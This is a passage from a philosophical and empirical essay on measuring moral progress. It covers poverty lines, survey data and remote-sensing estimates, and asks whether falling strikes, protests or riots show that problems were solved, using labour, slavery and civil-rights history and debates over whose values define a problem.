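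The World Bank bases its international poverty line on the lines that poor countries set for themselves. As Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains, the Bank converts the national lines of low-income countries into international dollars and takes the median. For the 23 countries with data, this was $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3. Inflation alone would have raised the old line to $2.38. Most of the rest of the increase came from countries that had raised their own lines after improving their household surveys. The better surveys recorded spending that older ones had missed, so people appeared to have more, and governments adjusted their lines to match.

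The Bank also received better data on incomes, especially from India, which showed that the world's poorest people were less poor than it had thought. Before the update, the Bank estimated that about 692 million people were in extreme poverty in 2024. With the new income data and a line raised only for inflation, the estimate would have fallen by about 150 million, to about 540 million. Raising the line to $3 instead added about 277 million people, which brought the count to 817 million.

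The effect differed between regions. The World Bank (2025) revised the 2022 rate up from 37.0 to 45.5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and down from 9.7 to 7.3 percent in South Asia. Both sets of figures describe the same year, but someone comparing an old report with a new one might think that conditions had become much worse in sub-Saharan Africa and better in South Asia.

The update changed the level of spending below which the Bank calls people extremely poor. None of these people became richer or poorer because of it, and on Wiggins's definition their needs stayed the same, since the same things would harm them as before. The level depends on what governments regard as an acceptable minimum, and governments of richer countries set that minimum much higher. The Democratic Republic of Congo's line is $1.48 a day and Germany's is $39.23. If the whole world used a line of $30 a day, as many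 rich countries roughly do, 80 percent of people would count as poor.

The choice of line matters less for trends. Our World in Data shows that between a third and a half of people lived in extreme poverty in 1990 and that the share has since fallen to about a tenth, a drop too large to depend on the exact line. A researcher studying whether needs have become less common can therefore use any reasonable line, as long as she applies the same one to every year. If she moves the line as a society becomes more ambitious, her count may rise, much as complaints do, because people no longer accept conditions they used to tolerate.

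### The surveys and their funding

Nearly all these figures depend on interviewers visiting households. Much of the data on health and living conditions in poorer countries comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which cover topics such as child deaths, contraception, schooling, water and toilets. The MPI relies heavily on these surveys, and both sides in the argument over contraception used them.

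The US Agency for International Development (USAID) supported the surveys for 40 years, until February 2025, according to The DHS Program. The Trump administration then ended a $236.8 million contract that was due to run from 2024 to 2029. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that this stopped more than two dozen ongoing surveys. bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* cites Our World in Data's count of 23. King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* explains that, for a time, new researchers could not obtain data from past surveys either.

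In July 2025 the Gates Foundation became the programme's largest donor by committing $39 million over three years. That is about $13 million a year, compared with about $47 million a year under the American contract. The grant pays for the website and data archive and helps complete some surveys. Other donors and the countries themselves pay for other surveys. By 2026 the programme was running again on a smaller scale. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had appeared in six months, but that funding was slowing and some countries were still looking for money.

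The World Bank estimates that two thirds of people in extreme poverty live in sub-Saharan Africa. It reports that sufficiently recent income surveys cover only 48.8 percent of the region's population, partly because Nigeria has no recent data.

When a survey is missing, statisticians usually fill the gap in the published figures with an estimate. The 2026 MPI has a poverty figure for all 95 countries without new surveys. If a famine or a good reform has changed people's lives in one of these countries since its last survey, that country's figure won't reflect it.

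### Estimating deprivation from a distance

Satellites photograph every village on earth, and phone companies keep records of nearly every call. These photographs and records cost much less per person than interviews, so researchers have trained models to estimate poverty from them.

In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa* (2020), Yeh, Perez and colleagues trained a model to predict the average wealth of about 20,000 African villages from satellite images. They measured wealth using DHS data on what households owned. In countries the model had not seen in training, it explained 70 percent of the differences in wealth between villages. They also compared the estimates with census data and concluded that the errors were about as large as those in existing surveys, which interview only a few households in each village.

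Phone records can be used to estimate the wealth of individuals. For *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On interviewed 856 phone users in Rwanda about their possessions and housing, then trained a model to predict each person's wealth from their pattern of calls and messages. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect, so the model explained about 46 percent (0.68 squared) of the variation in wealth between people.

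These impressive results are less useful for counting the poor than they first appear. A model with incomplete information does best, on average, by keeping its estimates close to the middle, so it tends to overestimate the wealth of the poorest places. Suppose wealth follows a bell curve and 10 percent of villages fall below some line. A well-calibrated model that explained 70 percent of the differences in wealth between villages would place only about 6 percent of them below it. For individuals, a model as accurate as the Rwandan one would place about 3 percent of people below such a line instead of 10. Researchers can correct the total if they know how much the model compresses the differences, but they need a survey to find that out.

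A measure of progress has to capture change, which is even harder to measure. Yeh and colleagues' model explained up to 50 percent of the differences in how much wealth had changed, and it reached that figure only after they averaged the villages in each district. Roofs and roads change slowly, and a family can go hungry for a season while both stay the same.

Both teams predicted wealth rather than need. A satellite image may show that a village has metal roofs and a paved road, but it doesn't show whether the clinic has any medicine or whether the girls go to school. Models can predict these things only indirectly, because they tend to go together with wealth. If a country abolished school fees and its poorest girls started attending, the images would look much the same.

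Newer models may be more accurate, and they could be very useful between surveys or in places too dangerous for interviewers. Togo used satellite and phone data during the pandemic to choose who would receive cash. But researchers train the models on poverty data from household surveys, including the DHS, so the models will become outdated if the surveys stop. Phone data also leave out people who have no phone, and in most poor countries those people are probably poorer than the rest.

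## Does less conflict show that a problem has been solved?

A fall in conflict does not by itself show that a problem has been solved, although conflict data are useful for tracking change quickly. ACLED publishes new figures every week, whereas a poor country may wait years for its next household survey. Suppose a town's tenants went on rent strike every year until 2020 and have not done so since. They may have settled the dispute with their landlords, but they may also have stopped because the landlords evicted the organisers or because they lost hope. Tenants also sometimes strike more often in years when their position is improving.

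### Quiet without a solution

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, repeat Tocqueville's story of an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution who wrote to her daughter about a tax protest in the village attached to the family's estate. The authorities had broken the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approved, because it would teach people to respect their governors and stop throwing stones into gardens. Buchanan and Powell use the letter to illustrate how extreme inequality blunts sympathy, but it also illustrates how repression can lower a conflict count without resolving the grievance. If the executions frightened the villagers enough, a dataset would show one year of conflict followed by many peaceful ones, even if the taxes stayed the same.

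In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung distinguished negative peace, the absence of direct violence, from positive peace, which requires the absence of structural violence. Structural violence is avoidable harm caused by how a society distributes power and resources, even if nobody attacks the people harmed. For example, hardly anyone could have prevented deaths from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century, but Galtung counted it as violence if people still die of it when the medicine exists.

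Researchers in the 1970s tried to measure this by asking how many deaths a population would avoid if it lived as long as people in a very healthy country, such as Sweden. In a stable population, the number of deaths per year is roughly the population divided by life expectancy. A population of 1.2 million would therefore have about 20,000 deaths a year with a life expectancy of 60, and about 15,000 with a life expectancy of 80. The difference of 5,000 is five times the yearly battle deaths UCDP requires to call a conflict a war, yet a count of open conflict could be zero. The economist Kenneth Boulding objected that poverty and war have different causes, and that calling both violence makes them harder to understand. He may well be right about the word, but a conflict count would still leave out these deaths.

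Martin Luther King Jr. had already used the same distinction in 1963, in his letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama. Eight white clergymen had called the city's civil rights demonstrations unwise and badly timed. King replied that the white moderate prefers "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace with justice. He also argued that the demonstrators had only brought existing tension into the open. If he was right, the number of protests in Birmingham that spring is a better measure of how many people were willing to express their grievance than of how many had one.

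A count of killings would have been just as misleading about the American South a decade earlier. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, had records of lynchings going back to 1882, and 1952 was the first year with none. This was a real improvement that campaigners had worked for decades to achieve, but segregation was still the law across the South, and most Black southerners could not vote. People who remember a threat may obey it for a long time without anyone carrying it out.

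### People who stop asking

The demonstrators in Birmingham knew that they were being wronged. Other people are quiet because they have stopped wanting what they cannot get. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference because he has unknowingly lowered his opinion of the grapes to fit his circumstances. Elster contrasts him with people who deliberately train themselves to enjoy what they have, and who tend to think better of the options open to them rather than worse of those they cannot have. Neither will complain about the grapes, so counting complaints does not distinguish between them.

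The economist Amartya Sen showed that deprived people can report fewer problems than people who are better off. In one of his examples, a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one in forty of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen also notes that people in the Indian state of Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar, even though they live much longer. People in Kerala have had more schooling and see doctors more often, so they are probably better at recognising illness.

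Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, because they had never known anything else. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to ask officials for water, electricity and a health visitor, so their complaints rose from none before their water supply had improved.

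Observers can easily diagnose adaptive preferences too often. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, where poor villagers were polite to rich ones in public but mocked them in private, worked slowly for them and sometimes stole their rice. Their wishes had not changed, but they knew that open protest was dangerous. A conflict dataset would show nothing for either Scott's villagers or Nussbaum's, though Scott's mainly needed protection and Nussbaum's needed information.

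### Where did the strikes go?

American strikes are a good test because the official series is long and shows a very large fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trends in Work Stoppages* gives the number of major stoppages that began in each year since 1947, meaning those that involved at least 1,000 workers and lasted at least one shift.

| Period | Average number of major stoppages a year |
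|---|---|
| 1950s | 352 |
| 1960s | 283 |
| 1970s | 289 |
| 1980s | 83 |
| 1990s | 35 |
| 2000s | 20 |
| 2010s | 15 |
| 2020–2025 | 24 |

The annual number of major stoppages was highest in 1952, at 470, and lowest in 2009, at 5. The time lost to them fell even more steeply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual work stoppages involving 1,000 or more workers, 1947* onwards records 48.8 million days of idleness for 1952, and its *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) reports about 1.5 million for stoppages that began in 2025. Someone who used strikes to measure trouble at work would conclude that Americans eliminated almost nine-tenths of it between the 1970s and the 1990s.

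Part of the difficulty is how stoppages are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not separate strikes from lockouts, in which the employer stops the work, so its totals include some stoppages that employers began. The programme used to cover stoppages by as few as six workers, but the Bureau's *Work Stoppages* explains that it has covered only major ones since 1982, so a strike by 900 nurses is not counted. But the threshold cannot explain the whole decline. Equitable Growth's *The once and future role of strikes in ensuring U.S. worker power* describes a broader count that the sociologist Jake Rosenfeld made from federal mediation records for 1984 to 2002. He included small firms and found that strikes peaked in the late 1980s and then fell sharply.

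Rhomberg points out in *The Return of Judicial Repression* that the decline in union membership alone cannot account for the fall in stoppages. The Bureau notes that stoppages also drop noticeably during and just after recessions, and the record low of 2009 came when about one in ten American workers was unemployed. Workers probably had the same complaints as before and were more afraid of losing their jobs, so the record low is poor evidence that relations at work were better that year than in any other since the war.

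Union leaders favour the explanation that workers fear being replaced. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed about 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally, and hired replacements. A 1938 Supreme Court decision had already allowed private employers to replace strikers, but unions say that Reagan's example made it acceptable. Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, tested this with 3,129 contract negotiations from the 1980s. Besides strikes, they counted "holdouts", in which workers stay on the job without a new contract after the old one expires, sometimes working slowly or sticking rigidly to the rules to put pressure on the firm.

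Strikes occurred in 10 percent of the negotiations and disputes of either kind in 59 percent, so there were almost five holdouts for every strike. Strikes became rarer in the 1980s, but disputes as a whole became more common. A researcher who counted only strikes would have seen conflict falling in a decade when disagreement was probably rising. Cramton and Tracy counted any contract signed more than a day late without a strike as a holdout, and some of those delays must have been harmless. But they found the same upward trend when they counted only delays of more than a week or a month, which makes the trend more credible.

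The threat of replacing strikers explains less of the fall in strikes than the unions suggest. Cramton and Tracy estimate that if the risk of replacement had stayed at its pre-1982 level, disputes would have been about 5 percentage points less common and strikes only 0.8 points more common. The threat mainly pushed unions from strikes into holdouts, in which employees keep working after their contract expires, and disputes became more common because holdouts cost less than strikes.

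*Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) offers another reason for the decline. Before the 1980s, workers who went on strike gained 5 to 10 percent in wages, but since then strikes have brought no increase in wages, hours or benefits on average. Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute this change to structural changes in the labour market and the worse labour relations that the controllers' strike signalled. If strikes no longer bring gains, sensible workers will avoid them however angry they are.

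Some of the decline in strikes may come from better bargaining, since a strike is expensive for both sides and a firm and a union that reach the same agreement without one are better off. The evidence on wages and holdouts makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. The recent rise in stoppages, from 7 in 2017 to 33 in 2023, may also not reflect any change in how employers treat workers. Cramton and Tracy found that employers are less likely to replace strikers when labour is scarce, so workers may be striking more because it has become safer to do so.

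### British slavery and its end

Conflict can also rise because people are correcting a wrong. Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher in Dewey's tradition, has studied how this happened with slavery. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she starts one lecture with John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to view it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

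Anderson argues that power distorts moral reasoning. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge the abilities and suffering of its victims, and they interpret moral principles in their own favour. Argument alone rarely corrects these errors, because the people who need correcting also judge the arguments. She therefore gives a large role to contentious politics, in which people press their claims through collective action such as petitions, boycotts, demonstrations, strikes and revolts. Such action makes the powerful notice claims they had been able to ignore.

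A conflict index for the British Empire would have left out much of the conflict over slavery and given a misleading picture of the rest. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures, but neither UCDP nor ACLED would count a petition. Floggings ordered by Jamaican planters would not have appeared in the data either, because they were an ordinary part of the working week and newspapers did not report them, so the island's figures for 1830 would have been close to zero.

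At Christmas 1831, enslaved Jamaicans led by the Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe refused to work without wages, and the strike became a revolt of perhaps 60,000 people. Soldiers and militia killed about 200 of them, and courts had more than 300 others executed. Fourteen white people died. In a population of roughly 370,000, that is about 140 deaths per 100,000 people, nearly fifty times the worldwide rate from organised violence in 2025. Excluding the executions as lawful punishment would reduce the figure by more than half.

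Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in 1833, after the revolt and the savage response to it helped turn British opinion against slavery. An index would have shown Jamaica at its worst less than two years before the most important improvement in its history. Buchanan and Powell write that the British Empire ended slavery without bloodshed, unlike the United States, where about 700,000 combatants died in the Civil War. That is broadly true of Britain itself, but it overlooks the revolt in Jamaica.

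Conflict figures from after abolition would also have been hard to interpret. Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. This was quite effective at avoiding conflict, because the slaveholders had allies in Parliament and the enslaved people did not. Until 1838, the former slaves also had to work for their old owners as unpaid "apprentices" for most of the week, and afterwards the two sides argued about wages and rents. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, holds that these disputes, in Jamaica and elsewhere, were critical in working out what freedom meant. Slaves were rarely in a position to dispute wages, so some of the new conflict existed only because slavery had ended.

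This one case of abolition is enough to refute the assumption that a society with more conflict must be solving its problems less well. It does not show that moral progress always needs contentious politics, and abolition took different forms elsewhere.

### Civil rights and the riots

The American civil rights movement is a harder test because the conflict had several causes. During ten weeks of 1963, the Justice Department counted 758 demonstrations in 186 cities, with 14,733 arrests. Congress then banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment in 1964, and passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. In Mississippi, about 7 percent of eligible Black adults were registered to vote before the act, and about 60 percent two years later.

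Most of the riots came afterwards. The sociologist Gregg Lee Carter counted 11 in 1964, 11 in 1965, 53 in 1966, 158 in 1967 and 289 in 1968, the year of King's murder. His count then falls to 124 in 1969, 68 in 1970 and 38 in 1971. The economists William Collins and Robert Margo used it in their study of how the riots affected property values. A researcher who used the number of riots to measure how well the country was handling relations between Black and white Americans would have concluded in 1968 that it was doing about 26 times worse than in 1964.

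She would have been wrong about Mississippi but right that something was badly wrong in the cities. The largest riots took place in Los Angeles, Newark and Detroit, where Black residents could already vote and the new laws changed much less. President Johnson's commission on the riots found that the most intense grievances concerned the police, unemployment and housing. The national count combined a problem that Congress had begun to solve with others that it had barely addressed. The fall in the count after 1968 does not show that anyone had solved those other problems, since much the same police forces still patrolled much the same neighbourhoods in 1971.

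Rising expectations probably added to the anger, as Gurr's work on relative deprivation suggests. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues more generally that moral standards rise faster than actual gains, which makes progress hard to notice while it is happening. But a government could use this explanation to dismiss any protest as a sign of success, so a researcher who offers it should be able to point to a specific improvement that came before the protest.

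Who used the violence also matters. In Birmingham the police attacked demonstrators with dogs and fire hoses, and that September members of the Ku Klux Klan bombed a church and killed four girls. An index that only adds up events counts a march and the bombing in the same total. ACLED records who took part in each event, so a researcher could at least separate the protests from the attacks on protesters. A rise in the attacks may be evidence that a movement is threatening someone's privileges, but nobody should count more people being killed as progress.

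### Power and conversation

These histories fit poorly with Kitcher's view in *Moral Progress* (2021) that people overcome moral problems through conversation, ideally one that is well informed, sympathetic and representative of everyone affected. A commentator in the same book replies that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the dominated eventually seized some power from those who dominated them. Kellogg's (2022) review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, adds a remark from a documentary about women's suffrage in America, that women took the vote rather than being given it.

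Kitcher can answer that he is describing how people should make moral progress, and that in the past they did it badly. He regards the failure to invite the suffragists to a conversation as an error that a better method would have corrected, and he thinks progress was slower and less steady than it needed to be. That is a fair answer to the historical point, but powerful people seldom adopt a better method because a philosopher recommends it, and Kitcher still needs to explain what would make them listen.

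Kellogg finds both sides too simple. The theory of power does not explain how people without power seize it, and the theory of conversation underestimates how much opinions depend on habit. He thinks long conflicts can change what the opponents want. When American women took over jobs during the First World War, for example, it became harder to argue that they were too delicate to vote. His other example is assisted dying. Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, went to prison for homicide in 1999, and Kellogg credits his defiance with moving the debate beyond whether such a death is suicide or murder. Many places now allow assisted death under special conditions.

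Conflict rises before the improvement whether the weak have to force the strong to concede or the strong have to see something new before they change their minds, so which account is right matters little for measurement. People would solve a serious problem without an increase in open conflict only under Kitcher's ideal conditions, and no researcher has data from a society like that.

The objection from power is also a reason to doubt that calm shows a problem has been solved. If change depends on who can put pressure on whom, a settlement may reflect the strength of the parties more than the merits of their claims. The £20 million paid to slaveholders was such a settlement.

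### People who cannot make trouble

Some groups never become strong enough to press their claims. Buchanan and Powell object that a morality could do the job that functional views assign to it while leaving such groups out. A majority can exploit a small minority at no risk to itself. People with severe disabilities may be unable to threaten others or contribute much to what others produce, and animals cannot organise. If morality exists to keep cooperation going among those who could disrupt it, it can ignore all of these groups without failing.

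Buchanan and Powell point to costly changes that many people consider moral progress, even though they prevent no trouble for those who pay for them. Governments spend a great deal on the rights of disabled people even when money is short, and many countries restrict experiments on animals and require slaughterhouses to reduce suffering. A conflict index would hardly register these changes. If a government closed its worst institutions for disabled people and found the residents decent homes, the index might record only protests by the new neighbours.

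Kitcher has tried to include the excluded groups. He argues that the poor are increasingly able to retaliate with modern weapons, so great inequality cannot last, and that domesticated animals have joined an enlarged cooperative society with human beings. Buchanan and Powell find neither argument convincing. The connection between global poverty and terrorism is too uncertain to give rich countries a selfish reason for treating everyone well. The argument about animals also does not cover wild ones.

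Kitcher has a better defence in his earlier reply to Buchanan, which implies that neglecting a disabled child is an altruism failure even if it never leads to conflict. If so, the objection doesn't defeat Kitcher's standard, though he still has to explain why the child belongs to the group whose wishes count. The objection is still decisive against using conflict alone as the measure.

### Adding need and freedom to complain

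A defender of the functional view can reply that nobody should have relied on conflict alone. Smyth reviews several such views and says they all take morality to reduce conflict in a way that lets people flourish together. A researcher who accepts the part about flourishing has a reason to count unmet needs from the start. In the British Caribbean, the enslaved population shrank between 1807 and emancipation, mainly because deaths outnumbered births. A count of early deaths that included enslaved people would have revealed a terrible problem in Jamaica's quiet years.

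The result also depends on which needs an evaluator counts. In the American South, the enslaved population grew rapidly, to about 4 million by 1860. Judged by survival alone, slavery there would have seemed far less serious than slavery in Jamaica, and perhaps a moderate problem. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to count autonomy as a need, as Doyal and Gough do, and slaveholders would certainly have disputed its inclusion.

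The defender can also argue for measuring conflict over a longer period. A quiet decade may only mean that people are afraid, but fear is hard to maintain, and an unsolved problem may eventually return as conflict. Sauer is optimistic about this and takes as his slogan Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. But mismanagement can last longer than a lifetime, as slavery did in Barbados, where it continued for about two hundred years. A longer period also gives the researcher more freedom to choose her result, so she should fix the period before she looks at the numbers. Riots in American cities rose 26-fold between 1964 and 1968, but fell by 87 percent between 1968 and 1971.

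Neither reply removes the need to know whether people could have complained. She could use expert ratings of free speech and assembly, such as those from Varieties of Democracy, but legal freedom is only part of what makes it possible to complain. The law on replacing strikers in private firms was the same in 1982 as in 1980, yet striking had become riskier. So she should also ask people what happened to the last person they knew who complained.

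With all three measures, she can distinguish cases that look the same in a conflict index.

| Open conflict | Unmet need | Freedom to complain | What the pattern is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Wide | People have solved a problem, or at least eased it |
| Falling | Falling | Narrow | Living conditions are better, but people may be hiding other grievances |
| Falling | Rising | Wide | People are resigned, poorly organised or unaware of the harm, or they accept a sacrifice as fair |
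| Falling | Rising | Narrow | The authorities are suppressing complaints about a problem that is getting worse |
| Rising | Falling | Wide | People are putting a wrong right, expectations are rising, or those who are losing privileges are fighting back |
| Rising | Falling | Narrow | People are fighting over something that the list of needs leaves out, such as political rights |
| Rising | Rising | Wide | A problem is getting worse, and people are saying so |
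| Rising | Rising | Narrow | A problem is getting worse, and repression is failing to contain it |

Only the first pattern is good evidence of a solution, and even then something else may have caused the improvement, such as a run of good harvests. The third and fifth patterns are the most ambiguous, and to interpret them a researcher would have to talk to people or read what they wrote. During wartime rationing, for instance, people may go short without protest because they think everyone is sharing the burden, and a researcher who saw only the figures might mistake this for resignation.

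The table is also harder to interpret when freedom changes. When a government stops arresting protesters, both the number of protests and the share that gets reported are likely to rise, so recorded conflict may increase for several years even if the underlying problem hasn't changed. A fall in recorded conflict is therefore stronger evidence that the problem has been solved if freedom is growing than if it stays the same.

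Testing indicators against history also has a built-in bias, because philosophers tend to choose struggles they now regard as just. In 1898 a white mob in Wilmington, North Carolina, overthrew the elected city government and killed many Black residents. The state soon took the vote from nearly all its Black citizens, cutting the number of registered Black voters from well over 100,000 to about 6,000. In a conflict index, Wilmington looks like Jamaica, with an outbreak of killing followed by years of calm. The table distinguishes them by freedom to complain, which grew for most Jamaicans and collapsed for Black people in Wilmington.

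But it separates them only if the researcher includes those people in the measure. The men who took over Wilmington said they had restored good government, and a Jamaican planter in 1832 would have thought an index that showed a sudden disaster was accurate. When we say the index was wrong about Jamaica, we rely on our judgment that the problem was slavery, not the revolt.

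## Does choosing what counts as a problem bring contested values back?

The functional view was supposed to make judgments like the one about Jamaica unnecessary, or at least less controversial. The objection that it can't do so has four steps:

1. Nobody can calculate an indicator of moral progress without a problem list, meaning the set of conditions that count as problems and the importance of each.
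2. Observation does not determine what belongs on the list.
3. People with different values draw up different lists.
4. So whether the indicator shows progress depends on whose values went into the list.

It is hard to deny that an indicator needs a list of what counts as a problem. Counting everything that anyone complains about still relies on a list, one that includes both the slaveholder's complaint about the runaway and the runaway's complaint about the slaveholder, and gives them equal weight. Using a language model to sort a million complaints into topics wouldn't help either, because somebody would still have to decide whether 10,000 complaints about parking matter more than 50 about torture. The other steps in the argument are more open to doubt.

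### Can observation settle the list?

Kitcher answers the second step by arguing that researchers can observe which conditions would frustrate almost anyone. The imaginary student in Mantzavinos's dialogue objects that Kitcher's idea of a function is "crypto-normative", meaning that it contains hidden values. Kitcher replies that the label does not matter as long as ordinary observation and reasoning show where the idea applies.

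Often, however, whether a condition would frustrate almost anyone depends on how the researcher describes it. A law against sex between men frustrates a minority if she describes it as a ban on sex with one's own sex, but it would frustrate almost anyone if she describes it as a ban on being with the person one loves. Two observers could agree on every fact about the law and still choose different descriptions. Kitcher counts the acceptance of same-sex love among his main examples of progress, so he needs the broader description. That description is better, but only because gay people's love matters as much as anyone else's, which supporters of the law denied.

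Observation can still change a list. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders, and millions of Americans were no longer classified as mentally ill, although nothing about them had changed. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to gay and straight men, and experts could not tell from the results which men were gay. Her findings contributed to the decision by removing one reason for calling homosexuality an illness. But the psychiatrists also had to decide that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or makes it hard to function, which they could not have learned from a personality test.

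The sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse went further in *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They argued that sociologists should define a social problem as the activity of people making claims about a supposed condition and demanding that somebody do something about it, rather than as the condition itself. A researcher who follows them can count claims without deciding who is right, but she will be measuring how active campaigners are. By this definition, the malnourished women whom Nussbaum describes in Andhra Pradesh would have had no social problem until a government programme encouraged them to complain.

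Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, give a different reason to doubt that observation can settle the list. They call social policy problems "wicked" and hold that they have no definitive formulation. Poverty, for example, partly means low income, but people have low incomes because the local economy is weak, because they lack skills, or for many other reasons. Deciding which of these is the real problem goes a long way towards choosing the solution. They add that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness.

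How people define a problem would affect how they measure it. Someone who thinks that poverty is a lack of skills might count vocational certificates, and a training scheme could double those without raising anyone's income. But much of this disagreement is about what causes poverty, not whether it is bad, and evidence can narrow disagreements about causes. People who blame the economy and people who blame the schools can agree to count how many families go hungry.

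### One birth rate, several problems

Disagreements about what is bad are harder to resolve. Roth's example is teenage pregnancy in the United States. Many Americans regard it as a problem but disagree about what the problem is. Some object to teenagers having sex before marriage. Others worry mainly that girls become pregnant without meaning to, or that young mothers end up poor.

We can't tell from the birth rate alone which of them is right. American women aged 15 to 19 had about 96 births per 1,000 in 1957, the highest rate on record, but most of the mothers were married and few people saw a national crisis. Americans began to talk of an epidemic in the 1970s, when the rate was much lower. By 2023 it was about 13. That is an enormous success if the problem was the number of births, but the decline doesn't show whether teenagers had less sex or whether those who became mothers were any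 better off.

Suppose a state offers teenagers free contraception. Unintended pregnancies halve, but teenagers have as much sex as before, and those who become mothers fare no better or worse than teenage mothers did before.

| What people take the problem to be | What a researcher would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers have sex before marriage | Unmarried teenagers who have had sex | No progress |
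| Girls become pregnant without meaning to | Unintended pregnancies | Half the problem solved |
| Teenage mothers are poor | The share of teenage mothers in poverty | No progress |

All three researchers could use the same perfectly accurate survey. Better data would not bring their results together, because they are answering different questions.

On immigration, people even disagree about which direction is progress. Fuerstein observes that supporters of Donald Trump and of the German party AfD would say that mass immigration was a failed experiment they have learned from. He thinks they are dangerously wrong, partly because they are mistaken about facts such as immigration's effects on crime. But correcting their facts might not end the disagreement. Someone who knows the crime figures could still prefer a country whose people share a culture and a history, while someone else prefers one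 in which people from many cultures learn from each other. The first would list the arrival of immigrants as a problem, and the second might list the number of people turned away at the border.

Fuerstein uses this example against Jaeggi. He argues that she can call the restrictions a failure to learn only by relying on convictions about how people should live together. Dewey's followers can reply that extreme proposals against immigrants would not survive a well-informed discussion among equals who sympathise with one another. That may be true, but nobody has been able to test it on a whole society. It also assumes, as Fuerstein acknowledges, that everyone's frustrations deserve equal concern. A nationalist who puts his compatriots first would reject that assumption.

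### Forced contraception and the neo-Nazi

Roth can reply that people's values limit what counts as a solution as well as what counts as a problem. A government could nearly eliminate teenage pregnancy by making every girl use contraception, and a count of pregnancies would show great progress. Roth denies that this would resolve the problem, because compulsory contraception violates the values that made teenage pregnancy a problem. People who worry that an early pregnancy takes choices away from a girl can't be satisfied with a policy that takes away her control over her own body.

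This is a good reply because it lets us judge the policy by the values of the people who have the problem, without an outside standard. Researchers can also apply it by asking people why a condition troubles them and then checking whether a proposed solution respects their reasons.

But the reply depends on people having the right reasons. In 1968 North Carolina sterilised Elaine Riddick, a Black girl of 14 who had become pregnant after a rape. The state's Eugenics Board approved the operation, one of about 7,600 sterilisations under its programme between 1929 and 1974. Officials worried about the cost of welfare and about people they considered unfit having children, and sterilising her did not conflict with either concern. Roth would surely be right to answer that Riddick's own values were relevant too, and that the board did not give them their due. But the board did not think a girl like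 her was fit to decide. To say that her values were relevant, we have to reject the board's view of her, just as Woolman had to reject his contemporaries' view of slaves.

Park (2024), in *Authority, Objectivity, and Progress in Naturalistic Ethics*, defends problem-solving against the charge that it reduces morality to taste. People can examine each of their aims in light of the others. A member of the Eugenics Board presumably wanted doctors to ask before they operated on his own daughter, and he could have wondered why Riddick was different. Park also draws on the philosopher James Lenman, who points out that some desires are stable over time and common to most people. A choice of problems based on such desires is far from arbitrary.

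It may still be wrong, because people can make their aims consistent in more than one way. The board member could have changed his mind about Riddick or looked for more reasons to think she was different. Park acknowledges a related limit in Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer with no personal stake in a dispute. People imagine this spectator with the moral understanding of their own community, so he may share its prejudices. Park looks to Dewey's collaborative inquiry to correct those prejudices, but this again raises the question of who takes part.

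People can also get rid of a conflict among their values by refusing to think about it. Roth considers a neo-Nazi who represses his doubts about his beliefs, and she concedes that he is a difficulty for her view. If he succeeds, he no longer feels troubled, and an interviewer would record him as content. One could object that he hasn't given the values behind his doubts their due, but he might answer that he no longer holds those values.

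A researcher might look for signs of repression in the Nazi, such as a refusal to read certain books or meet certain people. These signs would be useful evidence, but they would not show that he was wrong. A recovering alcoholic also avoids bars and refuses to dwell on the arguments for having one drink, and most people think she is right to. We judge the two cases differently because we think sobriety is good for her and Nazism is evil.

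### When the purposes of morality conflict

People who agree on what the problems are may still disagree about how much each one matters. On Kitcher's account, this happens when the functions of ethics conflict. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues argue that his attempt to derive moral guidance from the history of ethics fails at this point.

Take the conflict between equality and specialisation. Suppose a band that shares everything equally takes up specialised farming. On invented scales from −10 to 10, a researcher scores the change at +6 for resources and −4 for equality. If *w* is the weight of equality and 1 − *w* the weight of resources, the total is

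*6(1 − w) − 4w = 6 − 10w*

The change is progress if *w* is less than 0.6 and a step backwards if it is more. The researcher can't get *w* from her measurements of the 6 and the −4.

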